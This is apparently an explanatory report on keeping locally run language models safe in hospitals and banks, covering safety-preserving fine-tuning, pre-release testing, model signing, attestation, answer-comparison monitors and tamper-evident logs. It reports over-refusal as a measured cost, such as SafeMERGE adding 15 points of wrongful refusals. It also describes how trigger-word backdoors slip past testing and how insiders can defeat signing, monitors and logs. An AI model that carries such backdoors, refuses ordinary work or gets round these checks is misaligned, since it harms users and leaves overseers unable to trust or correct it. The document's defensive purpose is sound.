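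A team at Canada's National Research Council tested Safe LoRA independently for the Canadian AI Safety Institute (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*). The team fine-tuned four models on tasks with checkable answers, then sent them 1,840 harmful requests. Llama Guard, a separate safety model, judged the answers. The table compares the most accurate version that each method produced, so the training settings may differ within a row. Before fine-tuning, 5.1% of Llama's answers and 6.8% of Qwen's were judged harmful.

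| Model and task | Ordinary adapter: accuracy | Ordinary adapter: harmful answers | Safe LoRA: accuracy | Safe LoRA: harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, school maths | 68.5% | 6.9% | 67.8% | 3.2% |
| Llama 8B, science | 74.1% | 3.6% | 69.9% | 6.7% |
| Qwen 8B, school maths | 76.8% | 7.0% | 81.6% | 5.9% |
| Qwen 8B, science | 77.7% | 5.7% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

Safe LoRA helped both models on maths but made both less safe on science. For Llama on maths, the safest version the researchers found with Safe LoRA cut harmful answers to 2.5%, but accuracy fell to 49.7%, not much better than the 45.9% before training. These mixed results fit the finding by Ponkshe and colleagues that safety has no separate place in the weights. An organization could reasonably try Safe LoRA, but the projected adapter may not be the safer one.

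Other methods restrict the adapter while it trains. One of them, AsFT, suppresses changes at right angles to the same difference *V*, according to *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025). Another is SaLoRA. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, the small Llama model refused 99% of harmful requests after SaLoRA training on harmless data, compared with 95% after ordinary adapter training.

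### Repairing or merging the weights afterwards

Some methods repair safety after fine-tuning has weakened it. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first examined how medical fine-tuning had changed one layer of Llama 2. The refusal signal there was about a quarter weaker, mainly because earlier layers passed on less of it. Changes to the layer's own weights contributed little.

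Their method, SPECTRA, amplifies what is left. The engineer finds the refusal direction *r* in the original model, then runs harmful prompts through the fine-tuned model to see which parts of a layer respond most. A small permanent edit to the weights changes the layer's output from *h* to

*h*′ = *h* + β*r*

The value of β depends on the input. It should be large when a prompt activates the parts that respond to harmful requests, and close to zero for an ordinary question. This is the main advantage over plain steering, which adds the same amount to every request.

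SPECTRA requires the original model and a set of general harmful prompts, but no medical or financial safety data. In a Gemma model fine-tuned on financial data, it cut the success rate of harmful financial requests from 71.8% to 7.0%. The rate fell from 20.0% to 5.4% for a medical Gemma model, but only from 8.5% to 7.1% for a financial Llama 2 model. The comparison includes models that other people had already fine-tuned but not the original models, so it doesn't show how much of the 71.8% came from the financial training.

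After the repair, the financial Gemma scored 1.3 points lower on a finance test and 5 points lower on a reading test. Chhabra and colleagues also sent each model 1,000 harmless instructions to see whether it now refused too often. SPECTRA increased wrongful refusals by an average of 0.2 percentage points, while SafeMERGE, which repairs a model by merging selected layers, increased them by 15. Doctors would soon abandon an assistant that refused 15 more of every 100 ordinary requests. But these results come from SPECTRA's own developers, who adjusted its settings for each model, and a hospital would have to adjust them for its own.

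Merging can also combine two adapters. An engineer trains one on the task and another on safety examples, then adds them together, usually giving the safety adapter less weight:

Δ*W*(merged) = Δ*W*(task) + 0.5 × Δ*W*(safety)

Small programming choices can affect safety. Paramkusham at first added the adapters' thin matrices separately, which is easier but gives a different result from adding the full changes. On average, this raised the share of harmful requests that the models answered by 9.1 percentage points. Adding the full changes raised it by only 1.3 points, but also lowered Gemma's TruthfulQA score by about 0.04. Neither method made the models safer than ordinary training did, probably because the safety adapter had learned from the same unsuitable replies as before.

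A small network that runs alongside the model can also restore safety lost in fine-tuning. *HyperSafe* (2026) reports that ordinary adapter training raised the average share of harmful answers from 1–5% to 19–31%. Adding a network with 3–4% as many parameters as the model brought that share below 1% and changed accuracy by at most one point. Because the network is separate from the model, whoever controls the serving software can leave it out.

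### Why these methods suit an employer better than a developer

Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) concludes that no remedy is guaranteed to prevent harmful customization. This is a serious problem for developers that publish open weights. Meta, for example, can recommend that everyone include refusals in their training data, but anyone who wants a model without refusals will ignore the advice.

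A hospital employs the people who train its model, so it can put safety examples and an opening-word penalty into the standard training program. Its engineers have no reason to take them out. They want a model that writes good letters, and would probably welcome a setting that prevents an embarrassing accident. These measures only have to withstand the hospital's own data, which is much easier than withstanding an attacker.

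Someone who controls the training and intends harm can defeat all of these methods by deleting the safety examples, setting the penalties to zero, choosing a threshold so low that Safe LoRA changes nothing, or training the model again after the repair. Even a method that is left on may fail against harmful data. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports that when harmful examples made up 5% of the data, harmful requests succeeded 94% to 96% of the time after ordinary training and 84% to 88% of the time with SaLoRA.

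A practical advantage of Safe LoRA and SPECTRA is that the engineer can hand the adapter to a colleague in the IT department, who projects or repairs it without needing the training data. In experiments by Hsu and colleagues, projection undid most of the damage even when all the training examples were harmful. But they warn that an attacker who knows the method might find a way around it. The repair concerns refusals, and nothing in these tests suggests that it would remove a false drug dose the model had learned.

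### A test before release

None of these remedies is reliable enough for an organization to skip testing the fine-tuned model. The most useful test is to send the same requests to the original and fine-tuned models, with the same system prompt and settings, and compare the answers.

A hospital's test should include generally harmful requests, like the 330 in the 2023 study, and medically harmful ones, such as a request to forge a prescription. A bank could take its examples from *FinSafetyBench* (2026), a bilingual collection of harmful financial requests. The test should also include ordinary work, particularly questions that sound dangerous but deserve an answer, such as how much paracetamol is fatal, so that a model can't pass by refusing everything.

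If the original model answers 3 of 200 harmful requests and the fine-tuned model answers 6, the rate has doubled, but the increase may be due to chance. For example, four requests might have changed from refused to answered and one from answered to refused. If changes in either direction were equally likely, at least four of the five would be towards answering about 19% of the time. If the fine-tuned model instead answers 24, with 22 requests changing to answered and one to refused, chance is not a believable explanation.

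Automatic safety scores can be badly wrong. Paramkusham at first found that Llama failed to refuse 70% of harmful requests after training on legal data, but the real figure was 10%. The scoring program searched for phrases such as "I can't" and missed those with a curly apostrophe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that a Qwen model trained on multiple-choice questions replied to many harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard classified many of those letters as unsafe. They also found that after maths training, Llama 8B looked safer than the original model on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. A person should therefore read at least a sample of the answers, including some that the program marked as safe.

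Counting refusals can also miss safety problems. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini that still refused most harmful requests but produced threats and sexual insults in some of its other answers, which the original model had not done.

The hospital also has to test the exact adapter it plans to install. In one of Paramkusham's experiments, three training runs differed only in their random starting point, and the resulting models answered 2%, 15% and 69.5% of harmful requests. A passing result for last month's adapter is therefore very weak evidence that this month's is safe, even if the engineer trained both the same way.

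Someone other than the engineer should choose the requests, set the pass mark in advance and score the answers. Even an honest engineer who has spent three weeks on a model will be tempted to explain away a bad result. The scorer should also keep some requests private, as with the pharmacist's drug questions.

Even testing with private requests won't expose a backdoor. In the 2023 study, Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 100 harmful examples containing three trigger words and 100 refusals without them. The model then gave the worst kind of answer to 4.2% of ordinary harmful requests, up from 1.8% before training, a small enough increase that a hospital might approve the model. Adding the trigger words raised the figure to 63.3%. An engineer can also swap the adapter after the test, so the scorer should keep a copy of the file that passed.

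## Signing and checking model weights

A hospital that keeps a copy of the adapter or model that passed its tests can later check whether the server is still running that version. Comparing 140 GB byte by byte would be clumsy, so software compares short fingerprints of the files. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard way to do this for AI models, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). It builds on Sigstore, a free system for signing software.

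### Hashes, manifests and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The SHA-256 hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" starts with d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop to the end of the sentence produces a completely different hash, which starts with ef537f25. The same file always has the same hash, and nobody has publicly shown how to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

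A model consists of many files, so the signing program first writes a manifest, which lists the files and their hashes. An insider who can change a file can probably change the manifest too, so the program adds a digital signature so that changes can be detected. The signer holds a private key and gives everyone else the matching public key. The program uses the private key to compute the signature from the manifest, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the manifest.

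*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that one OMS signature can cover a model's weights, settings and tokenizer (which splits text into word fragments). The signature sits in a separate file, so signing doesn't alter the model.

Organizations can sign model weights with their own keys and certificates, or use Sigstore and avoid having to manage a key. With Sigstore, the signer logs in with an existing account, such as a work email. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate for that identity and records the signature in a transparency log, a public list where new entries can be added but any edit or deletion is detectable. If someone signs a model with a stolen account, the real owner can find the entry in the log.

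A hospital server with no internet connection can't reach the public log, so it would need ordinary keys or a private Sigstore installation. Someone other than the signer should then record what was signed and when.

### Which publishers sign

According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025. It describes itself as the first major model hub to do so. OpenSSF reports that OMS has also been built into Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data.

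*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in only 132 of 63,182 model collections on Hugging Face, or 0.21%. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, so outsiders could not easily check the few signatures that existed. Both studies predate OMS, and there seems to be no newer count.

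Signatures would help when someone steals a publisher's account. JFrog (2026), which sells software security products, found 524 Hugging Face access tokens that people had accidentally exposed, and 454 of them still worked. A thief with such a token might be able to replace a company's model. If the company keeps its signing key somewhere else, the thief can't sign the replacement as the company, and a hospital that requires the company's signature will reject it.

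### A 70-billion-parameter model from download to start-up

At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 GB. Its developer might split it into 30 weight files of just under 5 GB, plus a few small files. A hospital could handle it in four steps:

1. An engineer downloads the files to a machine that doctors don't use and checks the publisher's signature. If there isn't one, the engineer can compare the hashes with those on the download site. This catches a damaged download, but not a model that someone altered on the site.
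2. Someone else tests that copy.
3. If it passes, an approver outside the engineering team signs it with the hospital's own key. The manifest is only a few kilobytes long.
4. Whenever the server starts, a program hashes the files again, compares them with the manifest and checks the approver's signature. It starts the model only if everything matches.

If even one byte of a weight file changes, its hash no longer matches the recorded hash, so the program reports the file's name and does not start the model. The mismatch doesn't show whether a disk failed or someone tampered with the file.

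An engineer who made the change on purpose could put the new hash in the manifest, but then the signature check would fail. The engineer could also delete the signature, so the program has to treat a missing signature as a failure. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) proposes the same rule for KServe, a widely used program for running models, and extends it to crashes of the checking software. Under this rule, anyone who can damage one file can take the assistant offline, so a hospital would want a second approved copy ready.

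An insider could also reinstall an older version that the hospital had signed and later withdrawn because of a fault, since its signature would still be valid. Kliukovkin's design therefore checks the signer, the model's name and, where available, its version. The hospital would also need an up-to-date list of approved versions that the engineer can't edit.

The check adds little time if the software hashes the files while they download. In Kliukovkin's test with 140 GB of files, hashing added less than 0.1% to a download of about 37 minutes. Reading the files again afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes. A hospital that stores the model on the server has to read the files at every start anyway, so it could hash them as they load. On the slow disk in this test, a separate check would delay each restart by about 20 minutes, which would tempt a system administrator to skip it during an outage.

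Someone can still change the files after the check. In KServe, restarting only the model server would reuse the stored files without checking them again. Making the files read-only for the serving software helps. The hospital also has to block vLLM's function for updating weights on a running server, because that function doesn't touch the files.

### When staff compress or fine-tune the model

Compressing the 140 GB model to roughly four bits per parameter shrinks it to about 40 GB, so it fits on one large GPU. The compressed files have new hashes, so the publisher's signature can't verify them, and the hospital has to approve the model again.

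Many organizations download a copy of a model that someone else has compressed. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most popular collections of such copies in GGUF, a common format. None of the collections recorded enough information for an outsider to rebuild the files exactly and confirm that they came from the original model. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four collections and succeeded with only one using the published information. They succeeded with seven after adding two missing details: how strongly each part of the model had been compressed, and a compiler setting that affects rounding.

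A hospital can avoid this problem by compressing the signed original itself. In Liu and Tsai's tests, the same program on the same machine produced identical files every time. A colleague could therefore repeat the compression and compare hashes, and a match would show the engineer had added nothing. By default, three of four compression formats gave different files when run on two types of processor. Changing a compiler setting made all four match, with no measurable loss of quality in the model they tested.

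The hospital still has to test the compressed version. Liu and Tsai point to earlier research on original models that an attacker has designed to become harmful when someone compresses them, even without tampering. If the hospital rebuilt the compressed version from such an original, the two copies would match perfectly and the check would not reveal the harm.

Fine-tuning is harder to verify by repeating the process and comparing the results, because repeated training on a GPU often gives slightly different weights. The approver therefore still has to review the training data and test results. The new manifest should list the adapter and the original model together, so that the server accepts only that combination.

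### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that the files are the ones the key holder signed. An insider can still change the model's answers in several ways without changing those files.

| What could go wrong | Why the check still passes | Extra measure |
|---|---|---|
| The model was already bad when the approver signed it | The files haven't changed | Test the model and scan it for hidden behaviour before signing; keep a list of withdrawn versions |
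| Someone changes the system prompt or chat template | These may be outside the signed files | Sign the whole configuration and load it from the signed copy |
| Someone adds an adapter | The original weights are intact | List the permitted adapters in the manifest; keep loading on a running server switched off |
| Someone adds steering code | The weights on disk are intact | Sign the serving software too; compare the running model with a clean copy |
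| An administrator holds the signing key | The administrator can sign anything | Give the key to a separate team |
| An administrator switches off the check | No check takes place | Have a second machine demand proof of what the server loaded |

A chat template is a small file that arranges the system prompt and the user's messages in the layout the model expects. Because it can insert text into every request, changing it can have the same effect as changing the system prompt. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that relied on these files, which publishers often don't sign. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs would have prevented the attack. Signing only the model's folder would not cover a system prompt stored in Open WebUI's settings.

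The signing key should never be on the server that runs the model. *model-signing 1.1.1*, the free program for making OMS signatures, works with hardware devices that hold a key. A small hospital could keep the device in the security officer's locked drawer and use it only after a clinician has signed the test report.

A server administrator who can change which public key the server trusts can get around signing without the approver's private key. The administrator could create a new pair of keys, sign an altered model and replace the approver's public key with the new one. Signatures made with the new key would then pass the check. Sigstore's check has the same weakness. The commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* show that the person who runs the check specifies whose signature to expect. Someone other than the server's administrator has to control which key or signer is accepted.

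### Remote attestation

Remote attestation lets one machine prove to another what software it has loaded. It requires confidential-computing hardware, which encrypts the memory of a virtual machine (a self-contained software computer) so that the administrator of the physical server can't read or change it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup in which Intel's TDX protects the CPU side and NVIDIA's confidential mode protects the GPU.

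When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the software it loads. The security team's computer then sends a random number, which stops the server from reusing an old report. The server returns the hashes and the number in a report signed with a hardware-protected key. The team's computer confirms that the signature comes from genuine Intel and NVIDIA hardware and compares the hashes with the approved ones. An administrator who has removed the signature check or added steering code can't produce a matching report, and the team can cut the server off from the chat page.

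The start-up hashes don't necessarily cover the weights, which often load later from an ordinary disk. In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built a prototype that also hashes a model's files and training data and puts the results in the signed report. It can attest to fine-tuning, so an approver could confirm that an adapter was trained on the letters a clinician had reviewed. The prototype slowed common operations by less than 11% compared with the same hardware without it. Confidential mode adds its own overhead, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts at under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and almost nothing for a 70-billion-parameter one.

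The prototype used an NVIDIA H100, the type of GPU that Magdeburg has. A hospital would also need a suitable processor and someone who can set this up.

Attestation can't show that the approved software is any good. It also reports mainly on what the machine loaded, so the approved virtual machine shouldn't let anyone log in and make changes afterwards.

Physical access is a more serious problem for an organization with its own server room. A cloud customer can hope that strangers won't get near the machine, but a hospital's system administrator may have a key to the room. The *TEE.fail* attack, by researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech, used a device placed between a server's processor and its memory to record the traffic. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers could extract the secret keys behind Intel's and AMD's protections and also defeat NVIDIA's attestation. Few insiders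 could build such a device, and a lock that takes two people to open would make it harder to install.

### Comparing a running model with a clean copy

An organization can also compare the running model's answers with those of a trusted copy. This can detect steering, a changed prompt or a fault in the serving software. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's service that made a model produce errors such as Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions. The bug went unnoticed for weeks, and checking the weight files would not have revealed it.

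Identical copies of a model don't always give the same answer to the same request. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, the size Saint-Luc uses, gave 80 different answers to one request in 1,000 attempts, even though it always chose the most likely next token. Tiny rounding differences, which depend partly on what else the server is doing, can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks as most likely.

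Their method allows for this. Models normally use random numbers to choose among likely tokens, so the tester gives the clean copy the same random numbers as the running model. More than 98% of the tokens then match. Where they differ, the method measures how much higher the clean copy scored its own token than the running model's. With 300 tokens, it could distinguish a model compressed to four bits from the original almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.999. (AUC is the chance that a test gives a random altered sample a more suspicious score than a random unaltered one; guessing gives 0.5.) The method was less sensitive when the two copies ran on different types of GPU.

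A hospital that had stored the random seeds could use this method to replay a random sample of real conversations overnight on a clean copy of the model. Because the questions come from doctors' everyday work, a system administrator could pass this check only by giving doctors the unaltered model or falsifying the stored conversations. Nobody would need to read patients' messages to run the replay.

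Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a cheaper test, which they suggest partly because an insider might plant a backdoor. It sends the single letter "x" and records the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to possible first tokens. After ten requests on each of two dates, it computes

*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the average values for token *i* on the two dates and *n* is the number of tokens. If *S* is larger than random variation would explain, something has changed.

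The researchers tried this method on 290 altered versions of five models with up to 8 billion parameters. Its overall AUC was 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test using 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for one that compares written answers. The method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Adapter training, which a hospital engineer would most likely use, was harder for all three tests to detect.

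A hospital that ran the test every hour would also need a strict threshold. With a 5% false-alarm rate, it would get about 438 false alarms a year, and staff would soon ignore them.

*API-TAIL* (2026) introduces a test for people who can see only the text on the chat page. It is designed to catch companies that secretly send some requests to a cheaper model. The test uses a clean copy of the model to measure how unlikely each answer is, then counts the answers that remain very unlikely after adjusting for settings such as the degree of randomness. On 26 services that appeared to be honest, it raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. The researchers then mixed in answers from other models, in 16 combinations of models and settings, and ran the test with 200 requests.

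| Share of answers from another model | Median detection rate | Lowest detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 55% | 0% |
| 10% | 99% | 0% |
| 25% | 100% | 7% |

The lowest rates all came from one combination, where the substitute was the previous version of the same Qwen model. Even these rates are better than the results of some earlier methods. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that one earlier method did no better than chance when 20% of the answers came from another model.

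None of these experiments involved a model with a single planted medical error. General questions would probably miss such an error, as medical exams do. Replaying real conversations is more likely to catch it, but only if the sample includes a conversation about the affected drug.

### How many organizations check

There seem to be no published figures on how many hospitals, banks or other firms check a model's signature before they start it. The closest figures come from a 2026 survey by Cloudsmith, which sells tools for managing software files. Cloudsmith's article *The AI speed trap* reports that 41% of teams made only basic integrity checks on their models, such as comparing hashes, and that 12% of organizations managed models together with their other software. It doesn't report whether the other teams checked their models more thoroughly or not at all.

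Other surveys measure easier practices. In a JFrog survey of about 1,500 professionals, 63% said their organizations validate the signatures of ordinary software packages before publishing them. Help Net Security's *Bridging the AI model governance gap* reports that 83% of organizations documented where their foundation models came from, based on a survey of more than 300 people by the software company Anaconda. A record that a model came from Meta doesn't establish that the files on the server are Meta's.

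Kliukovkin reported in July 2026 that users still had to set up signature checks for downloaded models by hand, and KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal to build in these checks. Small organizations therefore probably check signatures rarely. The signing program is free, and a competent administrator could add a basic start-up check fairly quickly. It may be harder to find someone outside the technical team to hold the key and refuse an unapproved model, especially when the engineer is in a hurry.

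## Logging what a local model is asked and who changed it

A hospital employee who uses an approved model to look for patients to blackmail doesn't change any files, so a signature check finds nothing wrong. To catch this, the hospital needs a usage log, which records who asked what, what the model answered and which tools it ran. A change log records who altered the weights, adapters, system prompts or settings.

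Investigators often need both the change log and the usage log. If doctors report a wrong dose on Wednesday, the change log might show that an engineer installed a new adapter on Monday evening, and the usage log would show which doctors had asked about the drug since then. This only works if every usage entry includes the version of the model and prompt that produced the answer.

A hospital's assistant may handle a hundred conversations a day but get a new adapter only once a month, so a person can read every entry in the change log. But someone has to actually read them. At ByteDance, if the former colleagues are right, an entry pointing to the culprit went unread for about four months.

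### What common software records

By default, vLLM does not log the questions users ask a model. Its documentation lists request logging as off by default and logging of statistics, such as how many requests the server is handling, as on. Red Hat's vLLM manual gives the same default for request logging. vLLM also writes a web access log, which lists the calls that reach the server but not their text.

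Older versions of vLLM logged requests by default. In the vLLM forum thread *No Received request after vllm v0.10.2*, a user pointed out that these entries had disappeared. A hospital that relied on them could have lost its usage log through a routine update.

Switching request logging back on may not be enough to record prompts. According to a reply in another thread, *Vllm 0.16.0 version log changes*, vLLM has logged the text of prompts only at its debug level, a very detailed setting meant for finding faults, since version 0.11.2. The person who asked had tried to select that level and still saw only the model's answers. The safest way to check whether a server logs prompts is to send it a test prompt and look for it in the log.

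Whoever runs the server can also turn off its logging. vLLM's *Logging Configuration* describes one setting that switches off all of vLLM's own log messages and another that hides chosen calls from the access log. The second exists because automatic health checks clutter the log. An engineer might carelessly use either setting to save disk space, or use it maliciously and claim the same reason.

vLLM usually can't identify the doctor behind a request anyway, because the request comes from the chat page. The doctor's name is in the chat page's database, next to the stored conversation. Requests that go directly to vLLM never reach that database, but the security team can look for them by comparing totals. If vLLM handled 400 requests on a day when the chat page sent 300, someone has probably bypassed the page. The team would have to count requests that the page makes by itself, for example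 to give each conversation a title.

Ollama, a free program popular for running models on a single computer, keeps even less that would help an investigator. Ollama's *Troubleshooting* explains where to find the server log and how to get more detail when diagnosing problems, but it doesn't describe any record of users. Ollama's *Authentication* states that local requests require no login, so the program has no name to record. The company can't supply the missing records, because it doesn't see prompts or data when a model runs locally.

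Changes to a model have to be logged separately from the requests it receives. The server's operating system can record which account overwrote a weight file, but an administrator normally has to set this up. If several engineers share an account, the log won't show which of them made the change. Changes to system prompts are easier to track because ordinary version-control software keeps every old version along with its author and date.

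Tool calls are a useful exception. When a model opens a patient's record or prepares a payment, the system that receives the request often keeps its own log, which the model's engineers usually can't edit.

### Servers that anyone can use

Some organizations accidentally let anyone on the internet send requests to their model. The security company Rapid7 scanned for servers exposed this way on November 10, 2026, and found 7,675 running Ollama, according to KIberblick's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026). On 4,209 of them, or 54.8%, it saw signs that strangers had already gained access.

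Rapid7 found these signs in the lists of installed models, which anyone can view on an open Ollama server. When a stranger loads or creates a model, the model's name appears in the list, so the list is a crude change log, though it doesn't show who made each change. The lists on 1,817 servers included models loaded from bare internet addresses, and those on 55 included coded paths to sensitive files, such as the file where Linux stores password hashes. This doesn't prove that anyone obtained the files. Some of the strangers' entries dated from June and were still there in November, so presumably nobody had checked those lists for months. A list without such entries is weak evidence that a server wasn't tampered with, because intruders can delete their entries.

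Other counts are much higher because they measure different things. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the scanning company Censys, found 175,108 Ollama hosts over 293 days. Of these, 36% appeared only once, and a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. A later Censys report counted 267,915 internet addresses across 44 AI products in July 2026, up 63% in nine months, according to *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026). Of those addresses, 113,926 ran n8n, a program that links AI agents to other services. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) adds that the findings don't establish whether attackers could exploit these systems.

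*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Mysterium VPN, which sells privacy software, found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which required a login at the web level.

None of these figures measures how many hospitals or firms have an open server. SentinelLABS traced 56% of the hosts it found to fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet connections, so many of the hosts probably belong to hobbyists.

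By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. But many engineers run it in Docker, a program that packages software so that it runs the same way on any machine. KIberblick warns that the Docker command in Ollama's own instructions opens the port to other machines, and that a common Linux firewall tool doesn't block it because Docker routes traffic around the firewall's rules. An engineer could therefore set up the firewall correctly and wrongly believe the server is private.

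Strangers find open servers quickly. Vectoral, a fraud-detection company, put 14 decoy model servers online in late October 2026, and the first malicious request arrived within five hours. Over four weeks the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses, according to *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026). About three-quarters of the requests were inventory checks, such as listing the installed models, and only about 6% of the addresses sent a request for a model to write anything.

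The log of a hospital's open server would contain internet addresses instead of staff names, but it would still be useful if strangers may have reached patient data. A European hospital that has to report such a breach generally has 72 hours after learning of it, and without a usage log it might not be able to work out which patients were affected.

### What the law requires

In the United States, hospitals must follow the security rule under HIPAA, the federal health information law. Its "audit controls" standard requires hardware, software or procedures that record and examine activity in any system that contains or uses electronic patient data, including a local model that reads patient records. Hospitals must also regularly review records such as audit logs. The rule does not specify what each log entry must contain, and lawyers disagree about whether its six-year retention period for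 documentation covers raw logs.

Memorial Healthcare System in Florida paid $5.5 million in 2017 to settle a federal investigation. For about a year, someone had used the login of a former employee of an affiliated doctor's office to open patient records every day, affecting 80,000 people. Investigators found that Memorial had not regularly reviewed its activity records as required, although its own risk analyses had identified the problem for years.

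The EU's AI Act is more specific, but only for high-risk systems. These must automatically record events throughout their lifetime, including events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, so the duty covers some changes to the model as well as its use. Providers and organizations that use a high-risk system must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. An organization that runs the system on its own server controls nearly all of these logs, while a hosted customer may control few of them.

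The Act's logging duties do not apply yet. They take effect with its other high-risk duties, on December 2, 2027 for a bank that uses a model to assess individuals' creditworthiness, and on August 2, 2028 for medical devices that count as high-risk. A hospital whose assistant qualifies as an in-house device will probably not have to keep these logs, though it would be unwise to go without them.

### Making a log hard to rewrite

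A log on the model's own server is only as trustworthy as the system administrator, who can open the file and delete a line. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. It uses the same kind of hash function as model signing:

1. The software writes the first entry, such as "Monday 18:40, engineer B installed adapter 12", and stores its hash, *H*₁.
2. When the second entry arrives, the software joins *H*₁ to the text of that entry and hashes the two together to get *H*₂.
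3. It continues in the same way, so that *H*ₙ = hash(*H*ₙ₋₁ + entry *n*).
4. An auditor recalculates every hash from the beginning and compares the results with the stored ones.

If someone changes "engineer B" to "engineer C" in the first entry, *H*₁ no longer matches the entry. If they replace *H*₁ with the correct hash of the altered entry, *H*₂ is wrong, because the software calculated it from the old *H*₁. Removing an entry from the middle breaks the chain in the same way.

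The administrator can get around this by recalculating every hash after the altered entry. An ordinary computer can recalculate 100,000 short entries in about a second, and the new chain will be consistent. Deleting the most recent entries is even easier, because the shortened chain is still valid.

A copy of the log has to sit on a machine that the model's administrator can't log in to. That machine should accept new entries from the server but refuse to change or delete old ones. The server should send each full entry as soon as it writes it. If it sent only the latest hash once an hour, an auditor could tell that someone had rewritten an older entry but not what it used to contain, and the administrator could still alter anything from the past hour without detection. In a hospital, the security team can run the second machine.

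Neither the chain nor the copy ensures that entries are true or complete. An administrator can stop the logging before swapping an adapter. If the server also sends a short "still running" entry every minute, the security team will be alerted when those entries stop. A more careful administrator could keep sending them and leave out the rest, so it helps to compare the log with records from other systems.

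Hash chains also make it harder to delete data, because removing a patient's details from an old entry breaks the chain. The hospital can avoid this by storing each conversation separately with a random number and putting only a hash of the two in the chain. It can then delete the conversation and the random number without breaking the chain, and nobody can recover the text by guessing at likely wording.

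### Reviewing 153 alerts

Nobody will read a hundred conversations a day, so an organization needs software to pick out suspicious ones. The difficulty is that misuse is probably rare. Take the 14,910 conversations at the Brussels hospital, and assume that 5 of them were misuse and that a monitor catches 80% of misuse and wrongly flags 1% of everything else:

- Real cases flagged: 0.80 × 5 = 4
- False alarms: 0.01 × 14,905 ≈ 149
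- Total alerts: 4 + 149 = 153

Even with a false-alarm rate of only 1%, just 4 of the 153 alerts (2.6%) are real. These rates are invented, and the 80% detection rate may be too high, because a monitor that reads only the text could easily miss misuse that looks like normal work.

The workload is manageable. Those conversations took place over about five months, so a reviewer would get roughly one alert a day. At ten minutes each, the alerts would take about five hours a month. Staying attentive is harder, since the reviewer would see a real case only about every five or six weeks and could get used to clicking "no concern". The security team could occasionally insert a made-up suspicious conversation to check that both the monitor and the reviewer catch it.

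An alert alone is not enough to accuse anyone. The monitor will often flag emergency doctors, who ask about overdoses because they treat them. The reviewer should look for facts outside the conversation, such as whether the doctor was treating the patient whose record they opened. The reviewer can usually check this in the hospital's record system in a minute.

Repeated alerts about one person are stronger evidence than a single alert. If the 149 false alarms fell at random on the hospital's 1,028 users, about ten people would get two each and probably nobody would get three, so four alerts from one account would stand out. But false alarms cluster on heavy users and certain specialties, so the reviewer should compare a toxicologist's alert count with those of other toxicologists.

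The hospital could also raise the monitor's threshold for flagging. If the higher threshold caught 60% of misuse and wrongly flagged 0.1% of legitimate use, it would produce about 18 alerts, of which 3 would be real. The reviewer could investigate each alert properly, but the monitor would miss two of the five cases of misuse instead of one.

Random checks are unlikely to find the missed cases. With the original settings, the 14,757 conversations the monitor passed include one case of misuse, and a reviewer who read 200 of them at random would have about a 1.4% chance of finding it. As with the bank's loan memos, random samples are mainly useful for finding widespread faults.

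### The case against keeping everything

A full usage log is a new collection of sensitive data. If the assistant copies a patient's history into each prompt, the log becomes a second set of medical records, possibly with weaker protection than the first. At a bank, it would contain clients' financial details and whatever staff wrote about those clients.

Leaving out names doesn't solve this. In *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations*, Weatherhead, Hasan and colleagues (2026) simulated doctors revealing up to eleven details about a patient one at a time, such as age group, ethnicity, main illness and medication, but never a name. After each detail, the researchers counted how many of 133,262 artificial patients still matched. A common rule treats a patient as poorly protected when this count, called *k*, is below 5.

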